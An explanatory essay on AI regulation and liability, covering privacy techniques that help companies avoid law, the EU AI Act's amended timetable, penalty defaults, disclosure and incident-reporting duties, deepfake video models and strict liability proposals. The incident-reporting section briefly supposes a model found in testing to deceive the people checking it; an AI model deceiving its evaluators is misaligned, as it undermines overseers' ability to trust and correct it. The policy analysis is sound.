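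Companies can combine records into a dataset without showing them to each other. Google knew who had seen its advertisements, and Mastercard had data about purchases in shops. Under a deal that became public in 2018, they linked this information using private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding matches between two datasets without either side revealing its readable data to the other. Google could then find out whether online advertisements led to sales in physical stores. A Google spokesperson said that neither side could see identifying information about the other's users. Yew and colleagues note that companies might once have refused to combine such data for security or commercial reasons, so a privacy technique made more tracking possible. They think the technique could also keep the exchange outside data protection law, but they do not treat this as settled.

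Companies can divide the work of training so that nobody is clearly responsible for the data. One way is federated learning, which may leave only the users responsible. Another is homomorphic encryption, which lets the developer hold the data while a cloud company trains the model on an encrypted version that it can't read.

Companies have already used simpler versions of this argument. Complaints in the EU say Microsoft called itself a "processor" of pupils' data, which under EU law means it acts on someone else's behalf, and called the school district the "controller". Microsoft still set the terms of storage and computation, while the schools had to handle auditing and transparency, often without the necessary money or expertise. These complaints are better evidence of avoision than the AI Act scenarios because they concern something a company did, but they are still one side's account.

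At the last stage, a system can affect people whose data was never in the training set. In research that Yew and colleagues cite, a language model inferred that a writer probably lived in Melbourne from their mention of a "hook turn", a driving maneuver common there. Anonymizing the training data does not protect that writer. Yew and colleagues therefore want companies that benefit from exemptions for anonymized data to owe a duty to everyone they use the system on. They also borrow an idea from patent law, where a product can infringe a patent if it does the same thing in the same way with the same result, even if it falls outside the patent's literal wording. Regulators could similarly consider what the finished system does and ask whether a privacy technique gives people meaningful protection.

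### Techniques that influence the rules

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge argue more broadly that privacy and safety techniques can help companies avoid existing laws and influence future regulation. They take this distinction from the law professor Tim Wu's work on file sharing. Their examples of avoidance are encryption, federated learning and synthetic (computer-generated) data. Their examples of influence are open-source releases, evaluations of what models can do, and alignment techniques, which are meant to make models behave as people want.

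In its 2021 comments on the draft AI Act, Google asked lawmakers to clarify that open-source software was out of scope, and the final Act included an open-source exemption. Google also argued that privacy techniques would make it difficult to comply with dataset requirements or give authorities direct access to data, but the final Act has no explicit exemption for these techniques. The comments show what Google wanted, but these two outcomes are weak evidence of how much its arguments influenced lawmakers.

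Yew and Judge also see companies presenting evaluations as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments, in which a developer promises to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of capability. When lawmakers propose binding rules, the companies say the science is too young. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of a California bill in 2024 that the immaturity of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". These positions can both be right, since a company can revise its own policy faster than a legislature can amend a law. The EU didn't wait for the science to mature, and since August 2025 the Act has required providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them.

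The best reply to Yew and Judge is that these techniques can give people real protection. *You Still See Me* acknowledges their proven security guarantees and describes uses in the public interest. In Boston, institutions contributed encrypted wage data to a study of racial and gender pay gaps, and the researchers computed the overall results without exposing the underlying records. Yew and Judge don't argue that the techniques are necessarily ineffective, but they treat effectiveness as separate from their analysis, which makes it less useful to a regulator. End-to-end encryption, for example, protects messages from hackers and also spares a company the cost of answering subpoenas, and a regulator can't tell from the savings alone whether users are better off.

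The Boston study suggests that a regulator could check whether organizers explain in advance which data they will use and exactly what they will calculate, and whether participants choose to contribute. The study met both conditions. Google and Mastercard used related cryptography in a deal they had kept secret from the public.

### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

When Yew and colleagues wrote *Red Teaming AI Policy*, they had little documentation of avoision under the AI Act. Most of their scenarios are hypotheses supported by examples from other fields, often outside the EU. They accept that courts may close some routes and that loopholes sometimes lead to useful innovation. Their predictions about high-risk systems remain hard to test because the main rules for those systems don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed those rules. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, according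 to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives the current timetable.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | General provisions and the original bans |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Most remaining rules; enforcement begins |
| December 2, 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
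| December 2, 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, including recruitment |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The Act mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. The delay therefore gives a hiring vendor a reason to release its software before December 2027 and then change it as little as possible.

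Yew and colleagues recommended that lawmakers clarify the Act's scope, use technical standards to close gaps, and consider requiring independent risk assessments. The Commission has clarified some of the scope, but through guidelines that don't bind the courts. It asked Europe's standards bodies for technical standards in 2023, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one harmonized standard, on quality management, by October 2026. The Commission hasn't requested any standards for general-purpose models. It instead refers companies to a code of practice, which doesn't give them the legal presumption of compliance that harmonized standards do.

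The European Union has moved little towards independent assessment. Providers of recruitment software can still assess their own compliance, and the Omnibus clarified that a product doesn't need an outside assessment just because it contains high-risk AI. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues instead that the Act overregulates and that the Omnibus amendments mostly bought time. If Raposo is right, companies will face much the same costs in 2027, and the same temptation to avoid them.

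Some of the amendments affect these strategies directly. AI that serves as a safety component of a product can count as high-risk, and the Omnibus ties safety functions to the purpose the provider intends. Software meant only for convenience or better performance has no safety function. This clarifies the rule but also gives providers another reason to describe their products narrowly. The EU's AI Office will now supervise both a general-purpose model and a system built on it if their providers belong to the same corporate group. A group can therefore no longer divide supervision by putting the model in one subsidiary and the application in another, but two unrelated companies, such as the AI company and the hiring vendor, can still answer to different authorities.

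Providers will find it much harder to avoid the new ban on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent by stating a narrow purpose. The ban covers systems intended to make such images and systems that can reproducibly make them, when this is reasonably foreseeable and the provider hasn't taken adequate precautions. Deployers may not use any system to make such images, whatever its provider intended. If lawmakers took the same approach to recruitment, an AI company couldn't avoid responsibility just by leaving hiring off its list of uses.

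## Which duties would make developers act earlier, and what do others propose?

A rule about foreseeable harm, like the EU's ban on systems that generate intimate images, works best when everyone already knows about the harm, and does less about harms that no one has looked for. In American negligence law, an injured person generally has to show that the harm was foreseeable, and Abungu (2026) points out that AI agents can adapt to new data and cause harm in ways no human foresaw. Courts ask what a reasonable company would have expected, so ignorance is not a complete defense. Still, thorough testing may produce evidence against the company that does it, and a company that tests very little can say it did not expect the result.

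In their 2022 paper, Yew and Hadfield-Menell propose using the penalty default, an idea from contract law, to get companies to disclose and reduce harm before it happens.

### Penalty defaults

The idea goes back to *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A mill stood idle because its crankshaft had broken, and a carrier was late delivering the shaft to the engineers who were to copy it. The mill's owners sued for their lost profits, but the court refused to make the carrier pay. Under the court's rule, someone who breaks a contract owes only for losses that arise naturally from the breach or that both sides had in mind when they made the contract.

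The parties can agree on different terms. An owner who warns the carrier about the idle mill can ask for full cover, and the carrier can then take more care and charge more. In 1989 the law professors Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner coined the name "penalty default" for this kind of rule, which sets a term that the better-informed party would want to avoid. Courts had traditionally filled gaps in contracts with whatever term the parties would have chosen, as Adler (1999) explains in *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale*.

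With AI, the developer is usually the better-informed party. In the hiring example, a simple version of such a rule would make the AI company pay a heavy penalty for harm it knew about but did not disclose, and much less for harm it had disclosed and tried to reduce.

A developer that cares only about money will disclose a harm when the expected penalty for not disclosing it is greater than the cost of disclosing and mitigating it. The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the chance that someone traces the harm to the developer. As a rough example with invented figures, suppose disclosure and mitigation cost $2 million. If the chance of tracing the harm is 50%, the penalty has to exceed $4 million. If the chance is 10%, it has to exceed $20 million.

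Splitting development among companies makes the AI company less likely to be penalized, because an investigator has to work back through the employer and the vendor to reach it. Lawmakers could respond with a larger penalty, but a startup with $5 million in the bank cannot pay $20 million, and a judge may hesitate to impose a penalty that large. Companies can also reduce their chance of being penalized by keeping poor records. A duty to keep good records would raise that chance, so a smaller penalty would be enough.

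Adler doubts that penalty defaults work as neatly as in the standard account, where a customer with a lot to lose has every reason to say so. Losses are uncertain, and a customer who asks for extra cover may reveal that it is more likely than others to suffer losses of any size. The carrier will then charge it more for ordinary cover too. If the customer stays quiet, it gives up full protection but pays the same price as safer customers, who in effect subsidize it. Adler extends the point to people who might harm others, writing that such a person "would not freely confess this trait."

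An AI company that discloses a bias in its model could likewise lose customers, pay more for insurance and draw a regulator's attention to its other products. If this costs it another $3 million, the penalty has to be two and a half times as large.

| Chance of tracing the harm | Penalty must exceed, if disclosure costs $2 million | Penalty must exceed, with $3 million in lost business as well |
|---|---|---|
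| 50% | $4 million | $10 million |
| 10% | $20 million | $50 million |

Adler's objection applies to AI, but lawmakers have more ways to answer it than a court does in a contract case. A rejected job applicant has no contract with the AI company and cannot bargain with it, so a legislature would have to set both the penalty and the terms for escaping it. It could make disclosure less damaging to the company, such as by keeping reports confidential while the company fixes the problem. It would still have to estimate how much companies gain by staying quiet, and Adler thinks lawmakers may be unable to get the information they need to do so.

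### Ordering companies to disclose

Lawmakers could also require disclosure. A regulator would then need to know which companies to ask, which is hard when a company uses a powerful model only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that a regulator may need to know a model's capabilities and the computing power used to train it before it can show that its rules apply, but it cannot demand this information until it has shown that they do.

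Registration is one solution. New York requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable kind, to file a disclosure statement with a state office before they develop, deploy or operate such a model there, and to renew it every two years. California's SB 53 has no such requirement, so regulators have to identify the developers on their own. Registration gives investigators a list of companies to start from, though it doesn't raise the penalty.

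Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, go further and propose that AI labs owe a duty of care to document and disclose how they develop their systems. They borrow from the rules for nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare. But *AI Regulation*, an essay on which Yew worked as a research assistant, warns that some disclosure rules may call for information that is impossible to collect. The AI company in the hiring example could report what it had tested, but it might be unable to determine how much of the bias came from any particular set of documents.

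Even a good test may not separate safe products from unsafe ones. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) examines when a regulator can keep out providers that break a rule without also excluding those that follow it. It finds that providers can use randomization to game some appealing requirements, including a minimum accuracy for every group of people. Suppose a rule requires hiring software to be at least 75% accurate for both men and women. One program is 95% accurate for men and 65% for women, and another has the opposite results, so both fail. A vendor that picks one of them at random for each applicant averages 80% for both groups and passes, although every applicant is still assessed by a program that fails the test. The paper also warns that making providers prove compliance could favor large companies, which can better afford the cost.

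The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents has a different weakness. It applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, but the Act's definition of a serious incident was written for AI systems, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The original draft covered only systems with a specific purpose, and lawmakers didn't adapt the definition when they added rules for models after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to certain harms, such as a death, serious damage to someone's health, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

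Such harms usually happen where a system is used, not at the company that trained the model. If a hospital's software gives dangerous advice, the hospital has the patient's records, but the model's provider may never hear about it. The provider might also discover in its own tests that a model can deceive the people checking it. Regulators would want to know, but the discovery may not count as a serious incident if no one has been harmed. Lawmakers could make the reporting duty more useful by requiring companies that use or build on a model to report incidents to its provider, and by defining some incidents by what a model does in testing.

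### Models or uses?

Many disagreements about AI law are about whether to regulate models or their uses. The case for regulating uses is that the same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. An invented fact is a nuisance in a writing assistant but could be a disaster in medical screening. Regulators who already oversee hospitals or employers know what harm looks like in those settings, whereas lawmakers writing a rule for the model would have to anticipate thousands of uses. Such a rule could also burden a developer whose customers never do anything risky.

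Rules for uses alone can also backfire, as in the simplified game that Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari present in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. One company, the generalist, builds the technology, and another, the specialist, adapts it. The two first agree on how to share the revenue. The generalist then chooses how much to invest in safety, and the specialist can add more. In the simplest version, safety is a single number, and a safer product earns more. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so doubling its contribution quadruples its costs.

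Suppose the companies share revenue equally and every other quantity in the model is 1. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, and the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. Now a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49. The generalist can stop investing in safety, because the specialist can still profit by meeting the standard alone. The product is then slightly less safe, at 0.49. The generalist's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25, while the specialist's falls from about 0.19 to almost nothing.

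The loss of safety in this example is tiny, but in the simple model, as long as each company gets some of the revenue, there is always a weak standard for the specialist that makes the product less safe than no standard would. A standard that requires at least as much safety as the companies would have provided anyway cannot have this effect. A strict rule for hiring software therefore avoids the problem, although it might still leave the vendor with most of the cost.

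Regulating both companies can work better. If the generalist must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist must raise it to 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies could agree to this without a regulator, but the specialist moves last and would earn more by breaking the agreement. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari suggest this could help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

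The model assumes that its specialist knows exactly how safe the technology is and can improve it at a known cost, which leaves out the difficulty that most concerns Yew. A real hiring vendor may not know that the AI model penalizes career breaks, so it could formally comply with a strict standard and still sell a biased product. That strengthens the case for a duty on the upstream developer, but the duty would have to include sharing information as well as reaching a safety level.

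Curl and Rozenshtein complain that the press calls hundreds of very different bills "AI legislation." To make the dispute more manageable, they suggest that lawmakers start with the harm they are trying to prevent. Where the law should act may then depend on the harm. For example, an employer is well placed to stop a recruiter from blindly following a ranking, but only the AI company can change what went into pre-training.

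### Evidence from video deepfakes

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which Yew and Hadfield-Menell co-wrote, suggests that upstream developers matter a great deal. To learn about fake sexual videos of real people who never consented, the researchers looked at which AI models people use to make sexual videos of any kind. They chose ten popular families of video models with published weights and counted search results for them on Reddit and on Civitai, the leading site for sharing models adapted to make sexual content.

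In the sexual forums searched on Reddit, two model families, Alibaba's Wan 2.x and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion, accounted for about 86% of the results, compared with about 40% in general AI forums. On Civitai, Wan accounted for 94% of sexual videos but also 91% of non-sexual videos, so its share may just reflect its overall popularity. The counts also include videos that harm no one. Even so, they suggest that a regulator could affect much of this activity by dealing with a few companies.

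Earlier image generators give some idea of what those companies could do. Stability AI trained its first Stable Diffusion models on poorly filtered web data, then filtered out adult content for version 2. Kamachee and colleagues found 37,075 models on Civitai that people had adapted from the first version and tagged as sexual, but only 186 from version 2. Most of this drop came from people avoiding version 2 altogether, since the study's ratios of sexual to other adapted models imply that the number of other models also fell, from about 76,000 to about 930. The ratio itself fell from 0.49 to 0.20, which is better evidence that filtering helped, although other changes to the model may have contributed.

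Users complained about version 2, and Stability AI appears to have gone back to training on sexual content for its next major model. The ratio then rose to 0.69. A company that takes precautions can lose users to one that doesn't, which is a reason to apply the same duty to all companies.

The developers also disclosed very little. None of the ten reported releasing its model in stages or using techniques after training to remove the model's ability to make sexual content. None reported testing whether users could bring out that ability through fine-tuning, even though adapted models cause much of the misuse. Alibaba's technical report has one sentence on filtering sexual content, without enough detail to judge whether the filter was effective. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten developers and received one brief reply. A penalty default would improve disclosure only if a vague sentence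 like Alibaba's did not count as disclosure.

Kamachee and colleagues conclude that developers who publish the weights of capable video models without suitable filtering or safeguards "foreseeably contribute" to harm they could have reduced. After what happened with image generators in 2022, such developers would find it difficult to claim surprise. Developers can no longer recall the models already in circulation, but the researchers argue that making abuse harder still reduces it, even if some people get around the obstacles.

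Other companies in the pipeline matter too. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies. Users then saved more than 5,000 of these models and uploaded them to another site, Hugging Face, where some stayed available for nearly five months. xAI kept control of its model Grok by not publishing the weights, but it didn't use that control to stop people from making as many as 7,751 sexualized images an hour in late December 2025.

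### Making developers pay

Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, already applies to AI developers in the United States, as Lawfare points out. An injured person can sue for negligence, or lack of reasonable care. According to another Lawfare article, a court could consider how carefully a developer designed and tested its system, or how carefully a customer used it. The rules described in both articles apply to every step of the pipeline, but the injured person still has to find out where the carelessness occurred.

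The law professor Gabriel Weil wants to make such cases easier to win. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* explains his argument that developing frontier AI belongs with unusually dangerous activities such as keeping wild animals. Developers would be strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay for the damage their systems caused however careful they had been. A company could no longer benefit from failing to look for a problem. The plaintiff would still need to show that the company's system caused the harm, which is the harder thing to prove when several companies have worked on the system.

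In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil argues that ordinary damages, which compensate people after the event, give companies too little reason to prevent disasters so large that no company could pay for them and no insurer would cover them. He would therefore add punitive damages in smaller cases that a court can still deal with, if the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller harm would also have reduced the risk of the larger one. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil also calls for compulsory liability insurance for training and deploying advanced AI. Insurers would then have a reason to ask for test results before anything went wrong, although a developer with bad results would have Adler's reason to hide them.

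Weil acknowledges that companies might respond by preventing the small accidents that serve as warnings while doing little about the risk of a catastrophe. To avoid this, Weil would tie punitive damages closely to how much preventing the small harm also reduces the larger risk. Courts would have to estimate that reduction for disasters that have never happened, and they probably could not do so with much confidence.

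Tech Policy Press is sympathetic to strict liability but argues that damages only move money from one party to another, and that lawmakers should add criminal offenses for preventable harm. Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind, which an AI system cannot have, so prosecutors would need to find a person at fault. Splitting the work among companies would make that harder too.

The EU has chosen a form of strict liability for defective products. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. It is due to apply to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, so an injured person could bring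 a claim against both a vendor and the company that trained its model.

The directive also has something close to a penalty default. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. This presumption raises the chance that a claim succeeds, whereas Weil's punitive damages would raise the penalty in the earlier calculation. But it takes effect only after someone is harmed and sues, so it encourages good records more directly than early warnings. It also would not help an applicant whom the hiring tool had unfairly rejected, because the directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination.
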